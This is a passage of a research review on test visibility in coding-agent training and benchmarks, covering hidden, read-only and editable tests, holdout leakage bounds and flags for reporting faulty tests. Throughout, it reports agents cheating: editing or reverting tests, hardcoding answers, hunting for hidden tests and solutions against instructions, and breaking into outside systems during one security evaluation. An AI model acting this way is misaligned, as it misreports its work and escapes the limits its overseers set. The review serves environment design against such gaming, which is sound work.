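In an ordinary project, maintaining the tests is part of the job. A developer who takes on an issue reads the existing tests to learn what the code should do, runs them while editing, adds one for the new behaviour, and revises any that the change makes obsolete. An environment that hides the tests or forbids changing them removes some of these steps, so an agent trained there practises only part of the work.

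### How often real changes touch the tests

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged (accepted into their code) between January 2025 and April 2026. About 16% carried traces of a coding agent, such as a bot account or a co-author line. Developers usually worked on these pull requests too, so the data doesn't show who wrote which test.

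| Merged pull requests that | With a coding agent | No agent detected |
|---|---|---|
| Change test code | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Add a test method | 38% | 30% |
| Modify an existing test method | 22% | 28% |

The last two rows slightly understate the true shares because the paper's counts include only the test methods its analysis tool could locate. Even so, developers working without a detected agent revised an existing test in more than a quarter of their merged changes.

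The totals mix projects that use agents a lot with projects that hardly use them. When Milanese and colleagues compared changes of the same size within the same project, the odds of adding tests were 1.50 to 1.58 times as high with an agent, depending on the kind of change. The odds were lower with an agent for modifying tests (0.70 to 0.76 times) and for deleting them (0.51 to 0.77 times). Unlike adding a test, which is fairly self-contained, revising one requires understanding what it checks and why that should change.

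One would expect this pattern if agents had trained in environments that discard or forbid changes to existing tests. But developers may also give agents different tasks, or tell them to leave the old tests alone, and the study can't separate these explanations.

Other counts are lower. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) found tests in 42.9% of pull requests that developers and agents wrote together and 40.0% of those that developers wrote alone. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor and colleagues, 2026) found test changes in 49.6% of agents' pull requests that modify code under test. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, only 35.9% of the Java ones and 22.5% of the Python ones had agent tests that increased the share of changed code the suite runs.

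Projects don't always insist on tests either. According to *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026), agents' pull requests had similar merge rates with and without tests. Milanese and colleagues also cite an older study of 61 Java projects. In half of those projects, fewer than a quarter of the bug-fixing commits touched a test. SWE-bench selects pull requests that contain tests, so its tasks come from the more carefully tested part of ordinary work, but the agent does that work without the testing.

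### A prompt that rules out test maintenance

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues published the full instructions for their agent in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on its own successful attempts and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The two steps together raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 39%.

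The prompt has four rules about tests:

- The agent may run the existing tests.
- It must "under no circumstances" modify them or add new ones to the repository, because this would cause an error in the evaluation system. It can write a temporary script to check its work, but has to remove the script before submitting.
- If an existing test fails because it needs updating to match the agent's change, the agent should ignore the failure, which the evaluation will not count.
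- If the test fails because the fix is wrong, the agent should correct the fix.

Suppose this agent gets the issue asking for `to_minutes` to raise an error for "0m". It changes the function and writes a script that confirms the error. The old test, which expects 0, now fails. The agent correctly decides that the test is out of date, deletes its script and submits. A developer would have turned the script into a permanent test and corrected the old one. The agent's version could not be merged in a project that requires every test to pass.

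The agent can still practise judgement under these rules, because it has to work out whether the test or the code is wrong, and it can lose the reward if it gets this wrong either way. If it changes the function back to satisfy the obsolete test, the hidden fail-to-pass test fails, and if it dismisses a real regression as an outdated test, a pass-to-pass test fails. But when it correctly decides that a test is wrong, it never gets to practise repairing it.

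Allowing the edits but discarding them before grading would not teach this either, because a good edit would score no higher than a bad one.

Such training plausibly teaches a model to leave failing tests for someone else, but Golubev and colleagues did not measure this. They evaluated the trained model with the same prompt, on benchmarks that ignore test changes. The habit may also depend on the instruction and disappear when a user asks for tests. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the prohibition and one with a reward for good test changes, and compare the pull requests they write under a neutral prompt.

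### Whether reviewers would accept the result

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Nearly all the patches had passed the hidden tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the agent patches that pass the tests. An earlier, smaller study (METR, 2025) also suggested that automatic scoring overestimates how well agents do in practice.

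Some of the rejected patches did not solve the issue or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR told the reviewers to ignore testing requirements because nobody had asked the agents for proper tests, so none of the rejections should be due to missing tests. The study shows that hidden tests miss a lot that reviewers care about, but it doesn't measure how many more patches reviewers would reject for lack of tests.

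The estimate is also dated, since the newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike a human contributor, the agents could not respond to the reviewers' comments. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

### Tests left behind by earlier work

Tests also protect earlier changes while somebody works on the next one, a use that a benchmark with separate tasks misses. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent receives each request in a new conversation and works on the code it left after the previous request. It can run code and write its own tests. Hidden tests grade the project after every request, but the agent learns neither the result nor that the request is part of a chain.

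On average, ten models passed every hidden test at the end of 51% of the chains. They succeeded on about 95% of single requests that started from correct code. The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because if each of 20 requests independently had a 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only 36% of the time. The agents did slightly better than that, getting through 39% of the chains without failing a request or breaking an earlier test.

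Failures caused by building on an unnoticed mistake are better evidence that something goes wrong in a chain of tasks. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on two versions of a project, one containing an agent's undetected mistake and one with the developers' own code. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the version with the mistake.

In a real project, the repository would contain the developers' tests for earlier features. Two runs of one experiment indicate how much those tests help an agent. Both measured how often the agent completed the next request when all the earlier ones had been implemented correctly, either by the agent itself or by the developers. In the first run, the grader applied the hidden tests for each finished request in the agent's workspace and left them there. In the second, it graded a throwaway copy of the workspace, so the agent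 never saw the tests. The tests for the current request stayed hidden in both runs.

Old tests can help an agent with a new request in two ways. Suppose the duration project already has `to_minutes`, and the next request is for a function that adds up a list of durations. If the agent breaks `to_minutes`, the old tests fail and it can repair the damage. The tests also show how the project names its functions, what they return and which error they raise for bad input. Cuadron and Gupta call this second benefit interface leakage because the hidden tests for the new function may depend on the same conventions, though a developer would consider it part of what existing tests are for.

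Having the earlier tests raised the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 on the next request by 4 to 5 points. The gain was about the same on the agent's code as on the developers' code. Across the four models compared, the tests changed the gap between the two kinds of code by −0.4 to +1.5 points, and every confidence interval included zero.

Only those two models had clean runs in both conditions. GLM-5.2 did 4 to 5 points worse with the earlier tests visible, but a proxy server problem disrupted that run. Kimi K3's two runs used different serving setups. Cuadron and Gupta therefore do not attribute either model's change in success rate to visibility. GPT-6 Astra ran only with the tests hidden. The same files provide both protection and hints, so the comparison also can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

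A difference of a few percentage points in the success rate per request could matter a lot over a long project. If 20 requests each had an independent 94% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed would be 29%. At 98% each, it would be 67%. This is only an illustration, because real requests depend on one another and the experiment always started from correct code.

The agents' own tests were a poor replacement. When four models wrote test suites from the specification alone, the developers' correct implementation passed only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model. Some of those failures may come from the specifications, since an ambiguous one could lead an agent to write a reasonable test that the correct code fails. Language models wrote and checked the specifications, no human has reviewed them, and two models failed to solve about a fifth of them in separate trials.

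When the agent received only a message that verification had failed and could make one repair after each failed request, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. But the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

### Guessing at the tests, or looking for them

Withheld tests may also draw an agent's attention away from the issue and towards the grader. Golubev and colleagues mention the evaluation system twice in their prompt, once as a reason not to edit tests and once as a reason to ignore failing ones. In the Qwen Team's review, 8.78% of rollouts showed an agent choosing its patch with the grader in mind.

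Some agents search for the answer. *Coding or Cheating?* tested nine models on 20 tasks from three large open-source projects. Nearly every model looked for an existing solution or for the hidden tests on at least one task, although the environment contained neither. The attempts were concentrated on the harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was on a task about a faulty build configuration, where the author considers that kind of search ordinary engineering.

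The author interprets the searching as a shortcut that models learned in training environments with leaked answers. That would fit the training results on rewarded shortcuts, but it remains a hypothesis because the study did not compare models with different training. The study also had no condition with visible tests, so it can't show that hiding tests causes the searching. Many of the searches were for the finished fix, which visible tests would not have supplied. The agents could also read the code but not change it, so an agent that got stuck could not try out a repair. This may have made searching more attractive than it would be in ordinary work.

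Good developers try to anticipate a reviewer's objections and the cases a user will run into, so an agent can reasonably think about how its work will be checked. This becomes a problem when the agent infers those cases from what it expects a particular test file to contain rather than from what the issue requires.

### The case for hiding the tests

Developers also rarely see everything that will decide whether their work is acceptable, such as the untested inputs users will try and reviewers' unwritten expectations. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench's setup as realistic because the model receives the code before the fix and the issue description, as a maintainer would. Cuadron and Gupta defend withholding the test results by arguing that an agent working unattended would not receive them.

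These arguments are reasonable, but neither source measures whether scores with hidden tests predict an agent's usefulness in a real project better than scores with visible ones. The resemblance to real project work also has limits. A maintainer can ask the person who reported an issue what they meant. In the pull requests behind SWE-bench, developers supplied the tests along with the fix, so they were not working towards tests that someone else had hidden.

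Developers of coding environments can withhold tests and still tell the agent everything it needs to build. If the instructions state all the new behaviour that the tests check, as Dan and colleagues require, the agent knows what to build but has to work out how to check it, much like a developer writing tests for a new feature. Meeting this standard takes effort. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging possible faults in the tasks.

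Training with withheld tests may teach an agent to write better tests itself. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks with hidden graders. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, or 0 if the agent broke any protected behaviour. The model's score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features in existing projects.

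The researchers then read pairs of attempts at the same task, one from before training and one from after. Both versions of the model tested their work often, but they tested different things. In one task, default parameter values had to work in both named and anonymous functions. The original model supported only anonymous functions, and every test it wrote used one, so all its tests passed while the hidden tests failed. The trained model first tested the named example in the specification, then tried anonymous functions, parameter lists spread over several lines, and other forms, looking for a case that would disprove its reading of the requirement.

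The trained model also found ways to check results when it had no correct answers to compare with. For a task that required a file decompressor, it first wrote a compressor. It could then compress its own data, decompress the result, and see whether it got the original back.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the better testing partly to the hidden graders. An agent that can't see the grading tests has to rely on its own, so attempts in which it writes tests based on the requirements catch more mistakes and tend to earn higher rewards than other attempts at the same task. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. It mainly compares the model before and after training, with no version trained on visible tests. The tasks also had unusually explicit requirements and gave partial credit, either of which could have encouraged more thorough checking. The researchers also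 point out that hidden graders are common in coding environments, so hiding the tests probably isn't the whole explanation.

The examples are also selective because they come from tasks the model failed before training and solved afterwards. They show how some successes came about, but not how often the trained model tests well. The researchers work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they have an interest in the result.

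Even if the explanation is right, the skill is narrower than test maintenance. The reward depends on whether the finished program passes the graders' checks, not on the quality of any tests the agent leaves in the repository. An agent can earn the full reward by using thorough temporary scripts and leave no tests for the next developer.

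## Arrangements between full access and none

Designers have options between giving the agent control of the tests and hiding them completely. They can let it read the tests but ignore its edits when grading, show it some tests and withhold the rest, or answer limited questions about the withheld ones. Most real environments combine several of these.

### Restored tests and locked tests

A grader that restores editable tests and one that uses read-only tests give the same source code the same score, but the agent can see different test results while it works. Suppose it tries to change 90 to 60 in `test_duration.py`. If the file is editable, five tests now pass in its working copy, so the agent has little reason to keep looking for the fault. The test on "1h30m" keeps failing if the file is read-only, and the agent may still repair the function.

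The lock is a nuisance when a visible test is out of date, because the agent has to submit correct work that fails the test. If the lock covers only existing files, the agent can still add new tests in a separate file.

Neither design stops the program from opening the test file while it runs and looking up the expected answer. Gabor and colleagues count this as hardcoding, and their grader catches it by keeping the held-out cases in a different file, where the program doesn't look. An agent can also influence whether the tests run without changing them. *The Verification Horizon* describes a rollout in which the agent reasoned about a setting that skips end-to-end tests under certain runtime conditions.

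### Three levels of access in ImpossibleBench

Zhong and colleagues compared full access, read-only tests and hidden tests on their original repository tasks and on impossible versions, whose tests contradict the instructions. With full access, the agent's edits to the tests counted in scoring. In the read-only condition, the grader reverted any edits to the tests before scoring.

Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and made attempts to edit the tests useless. This worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from special-casing or using objects that compare equal to any value.

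An honest agent benefits from reading the tests, which tell it what the code should do, and from running them. As long as the tests are right, it gains nothing from being able to rewrite them, so they can be made read-only without hindering it. Read-only tests don't stop an agent from writing special cases to pass them, however, because those are in its source code, which the grader has to keep because the honest fixes are there too.

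The near-zero rate for hidden tests is unsurprising, because an agent can hardly return 91 for "1h30m" on purpose if it has never seen the altered test. The few attempts that passed seem to have come from agents that made their solutions general enough to handle unexpected tests. The experiment therefore shows that hiding tests removes the opportunity to cheat on them, but it gives little evidence of whether the agents would have cheated given the chance. Because the read-only condition relied on reverting edits, the experiment also can't separate the effect of locking the tests from the effect of restoring them.

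An agent that can't edit the tests might special-case them instead. Qwen3-8B did not do this in the rough comparison by Jiang and colleagues, where shortcuts other than test edits stayed below 1% of attempts with either kind of access. But this was a small model with no prior training on a visible-test reward, and GPT-5 relied on special-casing much more.

### A visible subset with the rest held out

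Held-out tests can catch special-cased solutions that read-only tests miss, while visible tests still give the agent feedback. SWE-bench, *EvilGenie* and *SpecBench* all use this arrangement.

A single held-out test is enough to expose a lookup table, but subtler faults take more tests to catch. If a fault affects 10% of possible test cases and the designer picks the held-out cases at random, one case misses it 90% of the time, ten cases 35% of the time and thirty cases 4% of the time. But the agent can't learn from tests that the designer withholds, and a small suite has few tests to split between the visible and held-out sets. Showing the single fail-to-pass test of a typical SWE-bench task would reveal the whole check, so the designer would have to write more tests first.

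The held-out tests also have to be out of the agent's reach, for example on a separate machine, because an instruction not to look protects them less well. Efroni left a folder with the tests and a reference solution inside the agent's environment and varied how firmly the instructions ruled out using it. GPT-5.6 Sol read the tests in 14 of 88 runs with the mildest instructions, in 5 of 87 with firmer ones, and in none with the two strictest versions.

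Other models found ways around even the strictest level, which told them not to read the folder's contents. GLM-5.2 reasoned that running the scripts in the folder was different from reading them. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the grader's input file into its own workspace.

### A verdict, and a limit on how often to ask for one

A test service can run the grading tests on request and return only "pass" or "fail". The agent finds out whether it has finished, but gets no expected value to copy and no function name to match.

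The service should run the tests in a throwaway copy of the workspace, as Cuadron and Gupta did, so that no hidden file reaches the agent. Their agents completed more chains of requests, but also broke more working tests, when they could make one repair after a failure message with no details. A pass-or-fail result is therefore useful even without an explanation of the failure.

Designers can also limit how many times the agent may submit. In ImpossibleBench, where the tests were visible, extra submissions raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents become more inclined to cheat after an honest attempt fails.

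Whether allowing several submissions is worthwhile depends on how many tasks have contradictory tests. If one extra cheat cancels out one extra honest pass, it is worthwhile as long as fewer than three tasks in eight have such tests. Outright contradictions are surely rarer than that in most collections. But the agents could edit the tests on the original tasks too, so some of the three extra points may come from cheating.

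In that experiment, the agents could already read the tests. When the tests are hidden, repeated submissions cause another problem, because each result reveals something about the tests.

### How repeated verdicts leak a hidden suite

Suppose the agent from the duration example has a correct `to_minutes` and is trying to find out what the five held-out tests contain. It submits a version that deliberately fails on any input with both hours and minutes. Two of the five tests use such inputs, "2h15m" and "10h5m". What the agent learns depends on the form of the reply.

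| Reply | What the agent learns | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | At least one test combines hours and minutes | 2 |
| Number of tests passed | Two tests do | 6 |
| Result of each test | The fourth and fifth tests do | 32 |

An honest agent also leaks information unintentionally. Each time it keeps a change because it raised the score, it fits its program a little more closely to these particular tests.

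Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, analysed the same problem in statistics, where researchers check one model after another against the same held-out data. Their argument puts a limit on the damage. For coding tests, it starts with a program that somebody wrote without any knowledge of the n hidden tests. Its pass rate on those tests can exceed its true pass rate, meaning its pass rate over all the tests that might have been drawn, only by luck. The probability that the overestimate reaches ε is at most

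exp(−2nε²)

Now let the agent receive q yes-or-no answers before it submits its final program. There are at most 2^q possible sequences of answers. An agent that always reacts in the same way to the same answers can therefore end up with at most 2^q different programs, and each of them is fixed before anyone draws the tests. The probability that at least one of these programs is overestimated by ε or more is at most the sum of their individual probabilities:

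2^q × exp(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − d, the overestimate is no larger than

ε = √((q ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n))

For ten answers and d = 0.05, this is about 32 percentage points with 50 tests and 10 points with 500. Without any answers, it would be 17 points with 50 tests and 5 points with 500, because a small suite can be misleading by chance alone.

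More detailed replies increase the number of possible sequences. If the reply is the number of tests passed, it can take n + 1 values, so n + 1 replaces 2 in the formula. A separate result for each test allows 2^n replies, so q ln 2 becomes qn ln 2. The n then cancels out of the main term, and a larger suite no longer reduces that term. The table gives the bound for ten submissions.

| Reply to each submission | 50 tests | 500 tests |
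|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, and the agent stops at the first pass | 23 points | 7 points |
| Any yes-or-no answer | 32 points | 10 points |
| Number of tests passed | 65 points | 26 points |
| Result of each test | No guarantee | No guarantee |

With per-test results, one reply raises the bound to about 60 points, and three replies raise it above 100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

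The top row is lower because the ten submissions can produce only 11 sequences instead of 1,024, one for a pass on each submission and one for no pass. Dwork and colleagues use the same idea in one of their methods. If the answer is nearly always the expected one, a short description covers the whole exchange, so the exchange reveals little.

The limit on the overestimate is tighter if the final program passes every hidden test. A program with a true pass rate of p passes n independent tests with probability p^n. After ten yes-or-no answers, as before, the same counting argument limits the overestimate to 18 percentage points with 50 tests and 2 percentage points with 500.

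### What the bound assumes

The bound requires the designer to draw the tests independently from the population that matters. Real suites rarely meet this condition. Developers write several tests for one function and none for another, and if nobody thought of durations over 24 hours, no test covers them. Fifty related tests may provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones.

The answers must also be the agent's only source of information about the tests. An error message, a test name or the time a run takes can reveal more than the verdict does. The agent can make random choices, as long as they don't depend on the hidden tests.

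The bound is useless for a typical SWE-bench task, because with only one fail-to-pass test it exceeds 100 percentage points even before the agent asks anything. The bound also covers only the pass rate, and a program that passes 98% of all possible tests can still have a serious bug.

Finally, ordinary use may stay far below this upper bound. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied both the worst case and an ordinary one using machine learning competitions, where participants predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score on part of the data.

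In the worst case, a participant submits k lists of random guesses and keeps those that got at least half the labels right. These lists match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote among them matches even more often. The resulting list beats chance on the leaderboard by an amount that grows with √(k/n), where n is the number of labels the leaderboard uses, although the list has no predictive value. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000, the list did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

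The attack uses only one bit from each score, namely whether it was above or below one half. Yes-or-no answers can therefore cause errors that grow as fast as the bound allows. An agent with a hidden test suite has a harder job than competition participants, who know every input and lack only the labels, because it doesn't know the inputs either. And if the service returns "pass" only when every test passes, almost every random guess gets the same uninformative "fail".

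The ordinary case was a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public part of the data than on the private part, and the differences were within the range expected by chance. They suggest that people often use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest version clearly beats their previous best, which reveals little.

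Some people do overfit when they can resubmit. The students in Smith and colleagues' study learned only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, yet they overfitted about as much as the repair tools did.

### Giving out less with each answer

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's proposed remedy, is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. It relies on what *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls the leaderboard principle, that a researcher cares only whether a model improved on the previous best. Under the attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 makes it ten times as large. The guaranteed limit on the Ladder's error grows only about 1.4-fold over the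 same range.

Dwork and colleagues propose a different filter, Thresholdout, which compares a result on data the analyst can see with the result on held-out data. If the two are close, it only confirms that they are. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. In a coding environment, the visible tests could serve as the visible data, and the agent would receive information about the held-out tests only when its visible-hidden gap was large. This would probably need suites of hundreds of tests, since noise that hides individual results in a suite of thirty would also hide most real progress.

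Both methods need a score with many possible values, so they suit public leaderboards and large suites better than single repository tasks, which are scored pass or fail. They also assume that the organiser knows who is making each submission. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the hidden data that the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A team of agents that share what they learn poses the same problem, so a limit on submissions should apply to the whole team.

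### Letting the agent report a faulty test

All of these designs depend on the tests being correct. If an incorrect test can't be passed honestly and the agent has no way to object, the agent can only fail or cheat.

Zhong and colleagues let agents submit the text `flag_for_human_intervention` when they found an error in the task, which ended the run at once. On the conflicting repository tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

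The standard prompt already included an instruction to stop and explain if a test was flawed. But the environment then kept the agents going for a fixed number of turns and returned a message that their submission had failed. The flag gave them a formal way to object and also ended that loop, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

A flag helps only if the agent uses it instead of fixing the problem itself. In the earlier scikit-learn case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 repaired the code correctly and then reversed the altered check. It disclosed the reversal only afterward, in its final summary.

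In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models the nine *EvilGenie* puzzles with faulty tests. Some runs included a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority, and some included a written policy that prohibited hardcoding and changes to the test files. Each condition had 360 runs. A run counted as hacking if the model hardcoded an answer or edited a test file, even if the final program was correct.

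| What the agent received | Runs with hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

Agents did not use the tool to give up. Gomez checked the solutions with independent programs because the puzzles' own tests were unreliable. The share of correct solutions was 50.6% with neither measure and 52.5% with both. Six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely when they had both measures.

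All 19 remaining cases came from two Gemini models, and 15 of them were edits to test files. A restore step would have undone those edits, leaving four cases of hardcoded answers in 360 runs. Reporting and restoring therefore complement each other, at least on these puzzles.

The agents often noticed faults that they left out of their answers. Across all conditions, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but in the submitted answer in only 12%. They named the actual defect in 153 of the 154 reports they made with the tool.

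That accuracy figure doesn't measure false alarms, because every puzzle in the runs with the tool had a real defect. An agent might report sound tests just because it finds them hard to pass. Gomez included only models that hacked in at least 8% of baseline runs, which raises the baseline rate. The models were also told in the prompt that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the tool's effect includes the effect of being told to use it.

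### Which design suits which purpose

For training, the evidence favours letting the agent edit and run tests, discarding its edits before grading, and basing the reward on held-out tests in a fresh copy of the repository. Models rewarded on editable tests learned to overwrite them, and Qwen3.5-4B learned to hardcode in seven of ten runs when its reward came from a single visible test. Any feedback during the attempt best comes from separate public tests, as in *RLEF*.

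However, the reward itself reveals whether an attempt passed the hidden tests. Eight attempts at a task in each of ten passes over the training data give 80 such answers, and for a suite of 50 tests the bound rises to 76 points. The worst case is unlikely, but the attempts at pandas-53409 that earned a reward for reproducing the developers' exact sentence show how rewards can pass information about hidden tests to the model. A developer should therefore judge the trained model on tasks it was not trained on, since new attempts at the old tasks would be graded by tests that have already shaped the model.

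A reporting option would also be useful in training, but only confirmed reports should earn a reward. If solving a task earns a reward of 1 and any report earns 0.3, a model does better by reporting every task it expects to solve less than 30% of the time. Designers could plant contradictions like those in ImpossibleBench so that they know which reports are correct. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely, after agents in one of its security evaluations faced impossible tasks and broke into another company's systems. The experiments so far have tested reporting only in finished models.

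A benchmark should reveal less, because its purpose is measurement. It can let the agent run the project's existing tests, withhold the grading tests, and grade one final submission without feedback. The task description then has to state everything the grading tests require, as in the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Reports of faulty tests are worth recording but shouldn't change the score until someone has checked them. Over the years, developers will still tune successive models against the same hidden tests. The Kaggle data suggest that this may do less harm than the theory allows, but they come from only one competition.

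In everyday use there is usually no grading copy, and updating tests is part of the work, so banning edits would interfere with it. It makes more sense to let the agent edit the tests, then run both the original and edited versions and show the user the results. For the agent that changed 90 to 60, the user would see the changed line alongside five passes on the edited tests and four on the originals. A clear instruction to report faulty tests is easy to add, and evidence from ImpossibleBench and Gomez suggests that it reduces cheating in most models. No study has compared these arrangements in ordinary projects, so this recommendation relies more on inference than the other two.

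| Design | What the agent sees | What it can change | What it can still exploit | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests, restored at grading | All visible tests and their results | Code and tests, but test edits don't count | Special-casing; supporting files missing from the restore list | Working copy in training; in everyday use, with a person reviewing the edits |
| Read-only tests | All visible tests and their results | Code and new test files | Special-casing; reading answers from the test file; settings that skip tests | Tasks that never require a test update |
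| Visible subset, rest held out | Some of the tests | Code, and often the visible tests | Gaps that both sets share; held-out files left within reach | Training and benchmarks |
| Service that returns only a verdict | Pass or fail on hidden tests | Code | Repeated queries; details that leak through error messages or timing | Long tasks with large hidden suites |
| Limited graded submissions | A few verdicts or scores | Code between submissions | Each remaining answer; extra accounts or cooperating agents | Competitions; benchmarks should allow one |
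| Option to report a faulty test | Depends on the design it accompanies | Can object or stop instead of passing | False reports; giving up on hard tasks | An addition to any of the others, with checks on the reports |
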